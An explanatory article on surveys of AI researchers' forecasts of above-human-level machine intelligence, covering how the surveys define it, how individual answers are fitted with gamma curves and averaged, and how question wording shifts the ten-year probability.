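# How likely machine-learning researchers think above-human-level AI is within ten years

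## The surveys and the question they ask

Since 2012, several groups have asked artificial intelligence (AI) researchers when machines will match or outperform people at all, or nearly all, of the work people do. Respondents attach probabilities to dates instead of naming a single year, and the organisers combine the answers into one forecast. Public discussion is mostly about the year in which that forecast reaches 50%, and much less about how likely researchers think such machines are within the next ten years.

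Researchers' forecasts depend on which of two questions they were asked. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) describes an October 2023 survey of 2,778 people who had published in leading AI venues. Some participants were asked when unaided machines would outperform humans at every task. Their combined forecast gave a 10% chance by 2027 and a 50% chance by 2047. Because 2027 was only four years away, their forecast for ten years ahead was higher than 10%. Other participants were asked about occupations instead of tasks, and their combined forecast reached 10% in 2037, about fourteen years away, and 50% in 2116.

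### High-level machine intelligence and full automation of labor

The question about tasks concerns high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), which Grace and colleagues define as arriving when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". They tell respondents to ignore any part of a task where "being a human is intrinsically advantageous", such as sitting on a jury, and to "think feasibility, not adoption". AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, the previous round, used the same wording.

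This is a higher bar than the phrase "human-level AI" suggests, although Grace and colleagues put the question under the heading of human-level performance. Machines have to do every task better than human workers and at lower cost, so equalling a competent worker at everything would not be enough, and a single task that falls short delays the date. The tasks include physical ones. The same survey's narrower milestones include folding laundry and installing the wiring in a house, so a respondent who expects software to advance faster than robotics has to allow time for robotics to catch up. The definition does not require one machine to do everything, however. It also leaves open whether "human workers" means average workers or the best ones, so two researchers with identical views about the technology could give different dates.

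The phrase "feasibility, not adoption" excludes a large part of the economics from the question. Hospitals might go on employing surgeons for decades after a machine could operate better and more cheaply, because of law, habit or patients' wishes, but that delay doesn't count. For the narrower milestones, the survey defines a task as feasible if one of the best-resourced laboratories could build a system for it in under a year if it chose to. The HLMI definition has no such time limit.

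Respondents also had to assume that "human scientific activity continues without major negative disruption", so the HLMI forecast is conditional. Suppose a researcher gives HLMI a 10% chance within ten years on that assumption, sees a 5% chance of a disruption in the same period, and believes a disruption would rule HLMI out. Her overall probability is 0.95 × 10%, or 9.5%. The correction is small unless she thinks disruption is fairly likely. But the wording gives no examples, so she has to decide for herself whether a deliberate halt to AI research, ordered by governments or agreed among companies, counts as a disruption in the way that a war or economic collapse would.

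Full automation of labor (FAOL), the corresponding milestone for occupations, is reached when all occupations are fully automatable. An occupation is fully automatable when unaided machines can do it better and more cheaply than human workers, with the same exemption for jury service and the same emphasis on feasibility. Before giving a date for FAOL, participants estimated when machines could take over four jobs (truck driver, surgeon, retail salesperson and AI researcher) and named an occupation they expected to be among the last to become fully automatable. The assumption about undisrupted science preceded only the HLMI question.

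The two events are defined similarly, since an occupation is more or less a set of tasks. But the forecasts for them reach 50% about seventy years apart, and Grace and colleagues say they do not know why.

The term HLMI is older than this definition of it. Müller and Bostrom (2016), in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, wanted a phrase free of the associations of "artificial general intelligence" or "singularity", and they avoided "human-level" because the notion provoked resistance. Their HLMI can "carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human". The later surveys define HLMI as better than humans at every task, so an early date for Müller and Bostrom's HLMI is a weaker claim than the same date for the later one. Müller and Bostrom wrote that, in hindsight, they might have specified what "most" meant, and one expert objected that he could not say what a typical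 human was.

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an even looser term, and each survey that uses it has to define it. In October 2026, Cybernews polled 103 researchers about AGI, meaning systems that can do a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person. Playtech.ro reported in *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026) that 22.3% of them said AGI already existed. A respondent could believe that and still expect HLMI to be decades away.

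### What a probability and a date express

The percentages in these surveys are subjective probabilities, which express how strongly a person expects something to happen, from 0% (certain it will not) to 100% (certain it will). Nobody can calculate them from past cases, as insurers do for house fires, because there are no past cases of HLMI.

These probabilities still have a usable meaning. Someone who gives HLMI a 10% chance by a certain year thinks it is about as likely as drawing the one red ball from a bag of ten. If she is well calibrated, about one in ten of the things she gives a 10% chance will happen. A single outcome is weak evidence about her judgement. For example, if 2027 ends without HLMI, a forecaster who gave it a 10% chance by then will have given that result a 90% chance.

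One person's view of timing takes more than one number to state. It is a curve that gives, for every year *t*, the probability that HLMI will have arrived by then:

$$F(t) = P(T \le t)$$

where *T* is the unknown year of arrival. The curve never falls, since anything that has happened by 2030 has also happened by 2040. As Adamczewski (2024) explains in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, presentations of the AI Impacts results usually take this form, which statisticians call a cumulative distribution function. The 10% date is the year in which the curve reaches 10%. The 50% date is the year that the person thinks as likely to fall before HLMI as after it.

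The 10% and 50% dates can move independently. Suppose two researchers both give 2050 as their 50% date for HLMI. The first puts 10% on HLMI by 2030 because she thinks current methods might be nearly enough. The second puts his 10% date at 2045 because he is sure that several slow steps remain and fairly sure how long they will take. Reporting only their 50% dates would hide a sharp disagreement that matters for decisions made this decade. In the 2023 forecasts, the 10% and 50% dates are twenty years apart for HLMI and seventy-nine years apart for FAOL. Saying only that "researchers expect HLMI in 2047" leaves out how widely the forecast spreads its probability.

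A median is the middle value when all the answers stand in order, with half of them below it and half above. Müller and Bostrom's results show why survey organisers often prefer it to the ordinary average, or mean. Among their respondents the median 50% date was 2040 and the mean was 2081. The form allowed any year from 2012 to 5000, so a handful of people could pull the mean far into the future, while nobody could pull it into the past. (Both figures leave out those who ticked "never".)

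"Median" can also refer to one person's own 50% date, the midpoint of her uncertainty, and the two uses are easy to confuse. The headline years of the 2023 survey were calculated differently again. Grace and colleagues fitted a curve to each respondent's answers, averaged the curves, and read the dates off the result. This aggregate forecast gives a 10% chance of HLMI by 2027, but that doesn't mean that the typical researcher gave 10%, or that a tenth of researchers expected HLMI by that year. The average would be 10% if every respondent said 10%, or if one in ten were certain and the rest said zero. The share of respondents whose own ten-year probability is at least 10% is therefore useful alongside the average for understanding the early end of the forecast.

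### Planning for a date before the median

The Hungarian news site Portfolio.hu, in an article on the latest of these surveys, says the date matters in practice because it determines how long society, regulators and developers have to solve the safety problems. The 50% date is a bad deadline for that work because, even if the forecast is right, anyone who plans to finish by then has an even chance of being late. If a government needs eight years to draft a rule, pass it and train the people who will enforce it, it needs to know the probability that HLMI arrives within those eight years.

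How high that probability must be to justify action depends on the stakes. Suppose preparing early costs *C* and would avert a loss *L* if HLMI came within ten years, which has probability *p*. In expected-cost terms, preparation is worthwhile when *pL* > *C*. The avertable loss must be more than ten times the cost if *p* is 10%, and more than fifty times if *p* is 2%. For a planner with a ten-year horizon, the difference between 2% and 10% can change the decision, while a shift in the 50% date from 2060 to 2047 may not.

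Many risk-governance frameworks also call a 10% chance of catastrophe over five years "intolerable", a level that would normally trigger mandatory mitigation, according to IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* (2026). That standard does not apply directly to HLMI, because its arrival is not in itself a harm. A planner has to multiply the chance that HLMI arrives by the chance that things then go badly. In the 2023 survey, the median respondent gave a 5% chance of an "extremely bad" long-run outcome, such as human extinction, if HLMI exists, according to AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023). Multiplying this by a 10% chance of early arrival gives roughly 0.5%, assuming that early arrival does not change the chance of a bad outcome. This is well below the frameworks' threshold, but the outcome is far worse than the catastrophes they usually cover.

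It would also be a mistake to treat the early date as the forecast. In *Quickly, There's No Time* (2026), the blogger thezvi considers superintelligence in 2027 a realistic possibility and rejects plans that need more time than that. He equally rejects plans that assume 2027 and have no fallback if the crucial events come later. A forecast of 10% by an early date leaves 90% for later dates or never, and a sensible plan has to work in those cases too.

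The researchers surveyed are not specialists in forecasting. Grace and colleagues acknowledge that their respondents know the technology and its history but may lack general forecasting skill or knowledge of the non-technical factors that affect progress. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, likewise counts direct knowledge of technical progress as the strength of expert surveys, and lists the selection of respondents and how questions are framed among the surveys' weaknesses.

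### The surveys since 2012

Polls on this question are much older than the current series. Müller and Bostrom cite one that the AI pioneer Donald Michie published in 1973, in which 67 British and American computer scientists estimated when computers would show "intelligence at adult human level". In 2006, participants at a Dartmouth College conference marking the fiftieth anniversary of AI research voted on similar questions. Two further polls, at specialist conferences in 2009 and 2011, had 21 and 35 respondents. Müller and Bostrom thought a new survey worthwhile because the earlier samples were small and drawn from particular groups, and because they wanted answers that could be compared over time.

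The longest series since then is the Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI) from AI Impacts, a research project directed by Katja Grace that studies the future of AI. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reports the results of the first round, held in 2016. Later rounds kept nearly all the questions, so results can be compared across years. Zhang and colleagues ran a separate survey in 2019 with a reworded definition of HLMI, and their *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2021) covers another part of that questionnaire. The respondent numbers for the ESPAI rounds come from AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* (2026), and the details of the 2024 round come from Portfolio.hu.

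| Survey | Organiser | When | Whom it invited, and how many answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Müller and Bostrom | Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom, University of Oxford | 2012–13 | Participants in conferences on the philosophy of AI and on AGI, members of the Greek AI association, and 100 highly cited AI authors; 170 of 549 answered |
| ESPAI 2016 | AI Impacts and collaborators | 2016 | Authors at the machine-learning conferences NeurIPS and ICML; 352 answered |
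| Zhang and colleagues | Zhang and colleagues | 2019 | Machine-learning researchers |
| ESPAI 2022 | AI Impacts | June to August 2022 | Authors at NeurIPS and ICML; 738 answered |
| ESPAI 2023 | AI Impacts | October 2023 | Authors at five conferences (NeurIPS, ICML, ICLR, AAAI, IJCAI) and in one journal (JMLR); 2,778 answered |
| ESPAI 2024 | AI Impacts | December 2024 | Authors in the same six venues; 2,052 answered, and the analysis covers 1,580 |

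Fewer people answered each forecast question than took the survey, because AI Impacts gives each participant only some of the questions to keep the questionnaire short. In 2023, the HLMI forecast was based on 1,714 responses and the FAOL forecast on 774.

In the 2024 round, the 50% date for HLMI moved earlier again, to 2042. AI Impacts published the results in September 2026, about 21 months after the researchers answered, so even the newest figures in the series reflect what they thought before the AI systems of 2025 and 2026 existed.

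## How individual answers become a ten-year probability

In the ESPAI surveys, half of the people who answer the HLMI question give dates instead of a probability for ten years ahead. The organisers fit a curve to each person's dates and read a ten-year probability off it. The other half state a ten-year probability, but the organisers fit curves to their answers too, and the probability on the curve can differ from the one the person stated. The published forecast is the average of all these curves.

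### Two ways of asking

The organisers randomly assign each respondent, with equal probability, to one of two versions of the timing questions, and she keeps that version throughout. In the fixed-years framing, she states how likely HLMI is within 10, 20 and 40 years. In the fixed-probabilities framing, she states how many years until HLMI has a small chance (10%), an even chance (50%) and a high chance (90%) of being feasible. Either way, she gives three pairs of a year and a probability, which are three points on her curve *F*(*t*). For most other milestones, the last date is 50 years. Grace and colleagues explain that the 40 years for HLMI began as a mistake in an earlier survey, and they kept it for consistency.

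A respondent in the fixed-years framing gives her ten-year probability directly, while one in the fixed-probabilities framing gives the year in which her probability reaches 10%. If that year is five years away, her ten-year probability must be at least 10%, but her 10% answer alone doesn't show whether it is 12% or 40%, so the organisers need a curve to estimate it.

### Fitting a curve to three points

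AI Impacts turns each set of three points into a full curve by fitting a gamma distribution, a standard family of curves for waiting times. It gives the probability of arrival within *t* years as

$$F(t)=\frac{1}{\Gamma(k)}\int_0^{t/\theta}x^{k-1}e^{-x}\,dx$$

where Γ(*k*) is a constant that makes the curve level off at 1. The scale, *θ*, is a number of years, and it stretches the curve: doubling *θ* doubles every date. The shape, *k*, controls how the chance of arrival changes as time passes. If *k* is 1, HLMI has the same chance of arriving in every year, provided it has not arrived already. If *k* is above 1, that yearly chance starts at zero and rises. If *k* is below 1, it starts high and falls.

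Take a respondent in the fixed-probabilities framing who answers 5, 20 and 50 years. (These were the median answers to the three questions in 2023.) Her points are 10% at year 5, 50% at year 20 and 90% at year 50. The organisers look for the *k* and *θ* that make the squared gaps between the curve and her points as small as possible in total:

$$\sum_{j=1}^{3}\bigl(F(t_j)-p_j\bigr)^2$$

Here *t*ⱼ is the year in each pair and *p*ⱼ the probability. For her answers the best values are about *k* = 1.59 and *θ* = 15.6 years. The resulting curve gives 9.5% at year 5, 50.4% at year 20 and 89.5% at year 50, so it misses each of her points by about half a percentage point or less. Her ten-year probability is then

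$$F(10)=\frac{1}{\Gamma(1.59)}\int_0^{10/15.6}x^{0.59}e^{-x}\,dx\approx 0.24$$

Her answers imply only that the probability lies between 10% and 50%. The exact figure of 24% depends on the shape of the curve, but in her case the choice of curve hardly matters, since a straight line between her first two points gives 23%.

Now take someone in the fixed-years framing who answers 10%, 30% and 50% for 10, 20 and 40 years, again the median answers in 2023. The best gamma curve has *k* of about 1.28 and *θ* of about 40 years, and it gives 13%, 27% and 51%. This respondent stated a ten-year probability of 10%, and the fitted curve replaces it with 13%. (The gap between his 13% and her 24% comes from the framing, which the next section takes up.)

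### Discarded answers and "never"

Before fitting anything, the organisers clean the data. In 2023 they had 17,793 sets of answers from 2,752 people across all the milestones. Grace and colleagues dropped 555 sets, about 3%, because the probabilities went down over time, which is impossible for a cumulative probability. They dropped another 117 sets in which the probabilities added up to 100, if the same person had given descending probabilities elsewhere. They also removed 568 incomplete sets, 95 without a numeric year and 21 without a numeric probability. If no set fell under two rules, they removed 1,356 in total, or 7.6%. They converted answers given as a calendar year, such as 2033, into a number of years.

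The rule that excludes descending probabilities could slightly lower the ten-year average. Suppose someone misreads the question and divides 100% among three periods, writing 50% for the first ten years, 30% for the next ten and 20% for the twenty after that. His first number is a valid ten-year probability, and a high one, but the rule removes it along with the rest. Anyone who makes this mistake and answers in descending order thinks HLMI is more likely to arrive in the first decade than in the second, so the rule removes people with early forecasts. However, someone who writes 90%, 70% and 50% may have given the chance that HLMI will *not* have arrived. The organisers can't tell the two mistakes apart, so excluding both is reasonable.

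Some people given the fixed-probabilities framing write "never" or "infinity" instead of a number of years. In 2022 the organisers replaced these answers with the highest number that any other respondent gave, and in 2023 with 100,000,000 years. Grace and colleagues report that the choice of value had little effect on their analysis, as one would expect for the early end of the curve.

Suppose a respondent answers 30 years for a 10% chance, 80 years for 50% and "never" for 90%. A gamma curve can pass exactly through the first two points, and by year 10,000 it is indistinguishable from 100%. Coding "never" as 10,000 years or as 100 million years therefore gives the same curve, which misses the third point by ten percentage points and puts her ten-year probability at about 1%. Both codings misrepresent her, because she thinks HLMI may never come and the curve eventually gives it a probability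 of practically 100%, but that error is at the far end of the curve.

If someone answers "never" to all three questions, all her points fall at the same very distant date. A curve with a shape of 1 that reaches 50% at 100,000,000 years gives a ten-year probability of less than one in ten million. If the organisers had used 10,000 years instead, the probability would be 0.07%, which is also zero for practical purposes.

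"Never" answers were also rare. In Adamczewski's reanalysis of the 2023 data, the mean raw answer for a 90% chance of HLMI is 457,000 years, which is what four "nevers" among 875 people would produce. The mean for a 10% chance is 41 years. A single "never" would have raised that mean above 100,000 years, so apparently nobody in this group said that the chance of HLMI would never reach 10%.

### Averaging the curves

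The last step is to average the fitted curves, year by year. For *n* respondents, the aggregate forecast at year ten is

$$\bar F(10)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}F_i(10)$$

Each person's curve counts equally in the average, whichever framing produced it. Averaging the ten-year probabilities of the two respondents above, 24% and 13%, gives about 18%. In the 2023 data, the averaged HLMI curve reached 20% in 2031, according to Adamczewski, so its value for 2033, ten years after the survey, was somewhat higher.

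The headline dates come from the same curve. The ten-year figure is the average of the respondents' fitted ten-year probabilities. The 50% date is the year in which their fitted probabilities average 50%, not the average of their individual 50% dates.

### The average, the median respondent and the share

People who report on these surveys often confuse three figures: the averaged probability just described, the median respondent's probability, and the share of respondents who gave a probability of ten percent or more. Small panels of made-up respondents show how much these figures can differ.

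| Ten-year probabilities given | Average | Median | Share at ten percent or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2%, 5%, 60% | 22% | 5% | One in three |
| 10%, 10%, 0% | 7% | 10% | Two in three |
| 9%, 9%, 12% | 10% | 9% | One in three |

The first panel's average is three times the second's, but the share of its members who give at least 10% is half as large. A newspaper could report of the first panel that "experts see a 22% chance within ten years", although two of the three experts put the chance at 5% or less. Reporting only the second panel's average of 7% would hide that most of its members give 10%.

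These differences also appear in the real data. Among respondents given the fixed-years framing in 2023, the mean ten-year probability of HLMI was 18.3% and the median was 10%. For FAOL, the mean was 6% and the median was zero. A minority of respondents gave high answers, which pulled both means up.

Organisers don't always publish the share of respondents who give HLMI at least a 10% chance within ten years, but a published median can set a lower bound on it. If the median year by which respondents give HLMI a 10% chance is within ten years of the survey, that share is at least half. This follows because at least half of the answers are at or below the median, and a respondent's cumulative probability never falls over time, so anyone who reaches 10% by year seven is still at 10% or above in year ten.

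Conversely, if the median 10% year is more than ten years away, at most half of the respondents can have reached 10% by year ten. Fixed-years answers need no conversion. If the median ten-year probability is at least 10%, at least half of the respondents said 10% or more. In 2023 the median 10% year was 5 years away and the median ten-year probability was exactly 10%, so at least half of the respondents to each type of question gave a probability of 10% or more within ten years.

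"At least half" is a lower bound, and other percentiles can tighten it. If the answer at the 70th percentile is also within ten years, the share is at least 70%. The share of respondents who give 10% or more can also be much larger than the share who give more than 10%, because people like round numbers and many may answer exactly 10%. When the median is exactly 10%, the share above 10% could be well under half.

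The date at which the aggregate curve reaches 10% does not show how many respondents give HLMI at least a 10% chance by then. If ninety-nine of a hundred respondents gave a ten-year probability of 9.1% and the last was certain that HLMI would come within ten years, the average would be just over 10%. The aggregate curve would then reach 10% within ten years, even though only one respondent in a hundred gave a probability of 10% or more.

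An average well above 10% implies only a low minimum for the share of respondents who answered 10% or more. For an average of *m* percent, the share is smallest when some people say 100% and everyone else says just under 10%, which gives (*m* − 10)/90. For an average of 18.3%, that is about 9%. The median of the same answers puts the share at half or more, so it is much more informative here.

The word "median" makes the confusion worse. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* calls the 2047 date for HLMI "a median estimate", which is right if it means the midpoint of the averaged curve. A reader could easily think it means that half of the researchers named a year before 2047 and half a later one, but nobody could know that from the aggregate, and half of the sample never named a year.

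### What a gamma curve assumes

A gamma curve has two adjustable parameters, so it can match two points exactly but generally not three. Adamczewski's main technical complaint about the method is that the curve changes even the beliefs respondents stated. He found the median fit acceptable but judged more than 15% of the fits extremely poor. In the worst cases the curve matches two of the respondent's points and misses the third, which is always the 10% or 90% point and never the 50% point. One respondent put a milestone at 90% within 150 years, and the fitted curve put it at 99.98%. For another, the odds at the 10% point were wrong by a factor of 13, which turns a stated 10% into either 59% or less than 1%, depending on the direction of the error.

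He traces the pattern to the squared gaps. They treat a miss of five percentage points as equally serious at 50% and at 99%, although moving from 99% to 94% makes failure six times as likely and moving from 50% to 45% changes little. He recommends the log loss instead:

$$-\sum_{j=1}^{3}\bigl[p_j\log F(t_j)+(1-p_j)\log(1-F(t_j))\bigr]$$

This penalty grows very large when a curve approaches 0% or 100% at a point where the respondent did not, so the fitted curve can no longer match the other two points by missing the 10% point badly.

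A close match at three points isn't enough either, because a gamma curve can only represent beliefs with a simple form. It starts at zero on the day of the survey, eventually reaches 100%, and has at most one peak period in which arrival is most likely. Some reasonable views don't fit. For example, a researcher might think there is a 40% chance that current methods will succeed within ten years, and that otherwise they will fail completely and the field will need new ideas that could take most of a century. He might then answer 40%, 42% and 45% for 10, 20 and 40 years. A gamma curve can come within half a percentage point of all three, but only with a shape parameter of about 0.085, which puts a third of the probability in the first year. The fitted ten-year probability is still close to his answer, but the date at which the curve reaches 10%, less than a minute after the survey, is meaningless.

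These distortions have very little effect on the averaged forecast. Adamczewski refitted the 2023 answers with the log loss and saw hardly any change in the aggregate curve. He then tried what he calls flexible distributions, his own proprietary family, which passes through all three points exactly, and the effect was barely larger. Other standard families, such as the Weibull, also made little difference. He says he doesn't fully understand why the effect is so small, given that some of the errors look systematic, but suggests that most of the fits were good enough to outweigh the bad ones.

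That reassurance applies to the average, but not to the share of respondents at 10% or more. Moving one respondent from 9% to 11% changes the average of a thousand people by only 0.002 percentage points, but it moves that person across the threshold. The fitted curve for the fixed-years respondent above turned 10% into 13%, so a curve fitted to a similar respondent who wrote 8% could wrongly put them above 10%. Counting the share from the raw answers is safer. Both framings allow this, because one asks for the probability within ten years and the other asks for the year when the probability reaches 10%.

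The organisers still need curves to merge the two framings into one forecast and to compare forecasts for the same calendar year across surveys, since "in ten years" meant 2032 in one survey and 2033 in the next.

### Averages, medians and split panels

Whether one averages the curves or takes their median matters much more than the choice of curve. A median curve uses the middle respondent's probability at each year instead of the mean. Adamczewski compared the two for HLMI, FAOL and the four occupations, and each time the median curve started below the averaged one and later overtook it. At ten years, most people's probabilities are low, but a few high ones raise the average. Late in the curve, a minority with low probabilities pulls the average down. The averaged curve that AI Impacts publishes is therefore higher at the early end than a median curve would be.

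The average and the median can differ sharply when a panel is divided. If 51 of 101 researchers are sure that HLMI will arrive within ten years and the other 50 are sure that it won't arrive before 2100, the averaged ten-year probability is 50.5%, which none of them believes, and the median is 100%. If one of the 51 changes sides, the average slips to 49.5%, while the median falls to zero. The date at which the averaged curve reaches 50% also jumps, from within ten years to after 2100. The averaged ten-year probability is therefore much steadier than the averaged 50% date in a divided panel, which is one more reason to look at it.

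Adamczewski found that the HLMI answers were skewed but not strongly divided into two groups at any date. He found a strong split only for FAOL, where one large group of respondents put the probability by 2080 near zero and another put it near certainty.

Averaging the dates instead of the probabilities doesn't work, because a few huge answers pull the mean far above most of the others. For a 10% chance of FAOL, the mean answer was 508,000 years and the median was 40.

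Another method, the geometric mean of odds, gives more weight to people who are confident that something won't happen. Adamczewski's example is a panel of two who answer 1% and 10%. If the first person lowers her answer to 0.1%, making the event ten times less likely in her view, the ordinary average only falls from 5.5% to 5.05%, while the geometric mean of odds falls from about 3.2% to 1.0%. This is attractive if the very low answers reflect real knowledge, but a mistake if they reflect overconfidence. The method fails on the ESPAI data because a single answer of zero makes the whole result zero. When Adamczewski capped the extreme answers to get around this, he found that the ordinary average behaves roughly as if every probability below 10% were 10% and every one above 90% were 90%, which he considers an extreme amount of capping. This matters a good deal for a ten-year forecast, since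 many of the answers are below 10%.

He prefers the median, but has "very low" confidence that it is an improvement. A reader may want to know both the average, which combines all the researchers' probabilities, and the median, which shows what the researcher in the middle thinks.

Neither number shows how much the researchers disagree. AI Impacts draws a narrow 95% confidence band around its averaged curve, but Grace and colleagues point out that the band only shows how precisely the sample estimates the average view. It was narrower in 2023 than in 2022 because more people answered, not because they agreed more. A band wide enough to contain 95% of the individual curves would cover almost the whole chart. At ten years, the middle 70% of the fixed-years answers for HLMI ran from 0% to 50%.

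## How the wording of the question changes the answer

AI Impacts randomly assigns each respondent a version of a question, so if the groups' forecasts differ by more than chance would explain, the wording is responsible. In 2023, respondents expected HLMI about twice as soon when asked for dates as when asked for probabilities. They also gave far earlier dates for machines that can do every task than for machines that can do every occupation.

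### Dates or probabilities

Grace and colleagues report that the averaged 2023 forecast for HLMI reached 50% after 17 years, in 2040, among respondents who gave dates (the fixed-probabilities framing), and after 34 years, in 2057, among those who gave probabilities (the fixed-years framing). The published date of 2047 lies between them because about half of the sample answered each version. If the organisers had used only one version, the published date would have been seven years earlier or ten years later.

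The raw answers show the same ratio, so the curve fitting did not create this difference. In the fixed-probabilities framing, the median answers reached 10% after 5 years and 50% after 20. In the fixed-years framing, they reached the same probabilities after 10 and 40 years.

The typical ten-year probability is 10% in the fixed-years framing and, on the fitted curve, about 24% in the fixed-probabilities framing. The averages are higher, at 18.3% for the fixed-years group and, by a rough estimate, nearly 30% for the fixed-probabilities group. The second average has to be estimated because Grace and colleagues show it only as a line on a chart. Their combined curve for both groups reached 20% in 2031 and 50% in 2047, so it was at about 24% in 2033. Because the groups were nearly equal in size, that 24% should be about midway between their averages.

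Grace and colleagues found later forecasts in the fixed-years framing in 2016 and 2022, as they did in 2023. Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee objected in *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2019) that the 2016 survey included no statistical test of the difference and left it unclear which framing was more accurate.

A test came with the 2019 survey. Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues (2022), in *Forecasting AI Progress*, used both framings and ran a regression on the logarithm of the number of years until each respondent's 50% date, allowing for the respondents' backgrounds. The coefficient for the fixed-probabilities framing was −0.570. They describe this as timelines "57% shorter", but a coefficient on a logarithm has to be converted first:

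$$e^{-0.570}\approx 0.57$$

The dates were therefore about 43% closer. Given the standard error of 0.195, the reduction could be anywhere from about 17% to 61%, which includes the halving seen in 2023. Zhang and colleagues ask anyone who cites these results to add that none of them would survive a Holm correction, which sets a stricter standard when researchers test many variables at once. The 2019 result is weak on its own. The stronger evidence is that the difference has the same direction in all four surveys, and that the 2023 survey had more than 800 people in each group.

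Nobody has established why this happens, and Zhang and colleagues leave the cause to future research. One possibility is that asking for the year in which the chance reaches 90% suggests that it will reach 90%. A respondent who doubts this has to write "never" unprompted, whereas in the fixed-years framing she can enter a low number. Müller and Bostrom also asked for dates, but their form had a box marked "never", and 16.5% of respondents ticked it for the 90% date. In the 2023 survey, only about four people in 875 seem to have written "never" for that date. The two surveys reached different kinds of people and defined HLMI differently, so the box can't explain all of this very large difference.

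This explanation works better for the late end of the forecast than for the early end, because only 1.2% of Müller and Bostrom's respondents ticked "never" for the 10% date. Other features of the wording may matter more at the early end, though the two suggested here are guesses. The fixed-probabilities question describes 10% as "a small chance", and someone who pays more attention to the words than to the number might give the earliest year in which HLMI seems at all possible, which could be well before she would put the probability at 10%. In the fixed-years framing, the shortest period offered is ten years, and a respondent may take its place at the start of the list as a hint that a low number is appropriate.

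The fixed-years answers state the ten-year probability directly, but they aren't necessarily more accurate. If a respondent had a settled view, both questions would produce the same curve. When the curves differ, the answers don't show which is closer to what the respondent would say after more thought.

### Tasks or occupations

Asking about full automation of labor (FAOL) instead of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) has a larger effect. In 2023, the forecast probability reached 50% in 2047 for HLMI and in 2116 for FAOL, a gap of 69 years. In the 2024 round, the dates were 2042 and 2098, a gap of 56 years. The gap was 77 years in 2016, according to *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*, and 104 years in 2022.

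The gap between the forecasts for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) and full automation of labor (FAOL) is smaller at the early end, but it matters more for a ten-year forecast. In 2023, the HLMI forecast reached a 10% chance ten years earlier than the FAOL forecast. The averaged probability of arrival within ten years was well above 20% for HLMI and below 10% for FAOL.

These results are puzzling because doing every task seems to include doing every job. A surgeon's work consists of tasks such as examining patients, planning operations, cutting, stitching and explaining the risks. If unaided machines can do each of these better and more cheaply than people, it is hard to see what remains for the surgeon. HLMI should therefore bring FAOL with it, or arrive later. When one event guarantees another, the guaranteed event must be at least as probable by any given date:

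$$P(T_{\text{FAOL}}\le t)\ \ge\ P(T_{\text{HLMI}}\le t)$$

The forecasts give high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) a higher probability than full automation of labor (FAOL), although the definitions of the two terms suggest the opposite order. By 2037, for instance, the forecast probability is about 30% for HLMI and 10% for FAOL.

The definition of full automation of labor (FAOL) requires only that "machines could be built" to do each occupation. This is, if anything, more lenient than the wording for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), which makes the puzzle harder to resolve.

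However, no individual respondent gave inconsistent answers, because AI Impacts asked some participants the HLMI question and others the FAOL question. The inconsistency is between the two groups.

The share of respondents who gave at least a 10% chance within ten years depends more on whether the question was about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) or full automation of labor (FAOL) than on whether it asked for dates or probabilities. In both framings, at least half of the respondents gave HLMI at least a 10% chance within ten years. For FAOL, the median answer was 40 years to a 10% chance when the question asked for dates, and a ten-year probability of zero when it asked for probabilities, so at most half gave it that chance in either framing. A claim that "most researchers" see a 10% chance within a decade therefore has to specify the event.

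### Possible explanations for the gap

Grace and colleagues say they do not know the cause, but they point to several differences between the questions. The easiest to assess is the instruction, included only in the HLMI question, to assume that science continues without major disruption. Someone who fears war or economic collapse would set that fear aside when answering about HLMI but not about FAOL. This would make their FAOL forecast later, consistent with the survey results.

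The risk of a major disruption explains far too little of the gap between the forecasts for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) and full automation of labor (FAOL). If respondents regard the two as the same event and believe a major disruption would prevent it, they would have to put the probability of such a disruption within fourteen years at about two in three for disruption alone to reduce a 30% chance by 2037 to 10%. Some researchers may be that pessimistic, but it is implausible that the average respondent is.

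A more promising explanation is that the FAOL question comes after a series of questions about specific occupations. Respondents are asked about four named occupations, then about one they expect to be among the last to become automatable. By the time they reach FAOL, they have already estimated a date for a hard case, and FAOL can't sensibly come before that date. Respondents to the HLMI question don't have to think of the hardest task.

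The occupations people named suggest they took the exercise seriously. Computer and mathematical work was the most common category, with 91 answers, followed by the sciences with 77 and healthcare practitioners with 56. Many AI researchers evidently expect jobs like their own to be among the last to be automated.

The FAOL dates also moved together with the dates for this last occupation. Among respondents who gave dates, the 50% point moved about 32 years closer for the last occupation between 2022 and 2023, and about 38 years closer for FAOL, but only about 12 years closer for HLMI. The margins of error are wide, and the dates for FAOL and the last occupation should move together anyway if people understand the definition. But we would expect this pattern if respondents base their FAOL answer on the last job they can think of.

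The question about the last occupation cannot fully explain the anomaly, because respondents also gave later 50% dates for two of the four named jobs, surgeon and AI researcher, than for HLMI. They did so even though each job is a single occupation and HLMI means machines that can do every task. This suggests that part of the anomaly comes from the HLMI answers, which may be too early for what the definition literally requires.

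A forecast from outside the occupation questions shows a similar inconsistency. VentureBeat's *Survey says there's a 50% chance AI beats humans at all tasks* lists how many years away respondents put a 50% chance of several milestones. HLMI is 24 years away, and solving a long-standing problem in mathematics, such as a Millennium Prize problem, is 27. So respondents expected machines to do everything three years before they could do this one thing. This is weaker evidence of inconsistency than the surgeon forecast, because human mathematicians rarely solve such problems either, and a machine could be better than all of them and still need several years.

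Third, respondents may take an occupation to be more than a collection of tasks. In machine learning, a "task" often has a clear input and a measurable result, such as translating a text or classifying an image. A job also involves noticing what needs doing, dealing with colleagues and taking responsibility when something goes wrong. A researcher who reads "every task" as "everything we could write a test for" could, without contradiction, expect full automation of labor (FAOL) much later than AI that can do every task.

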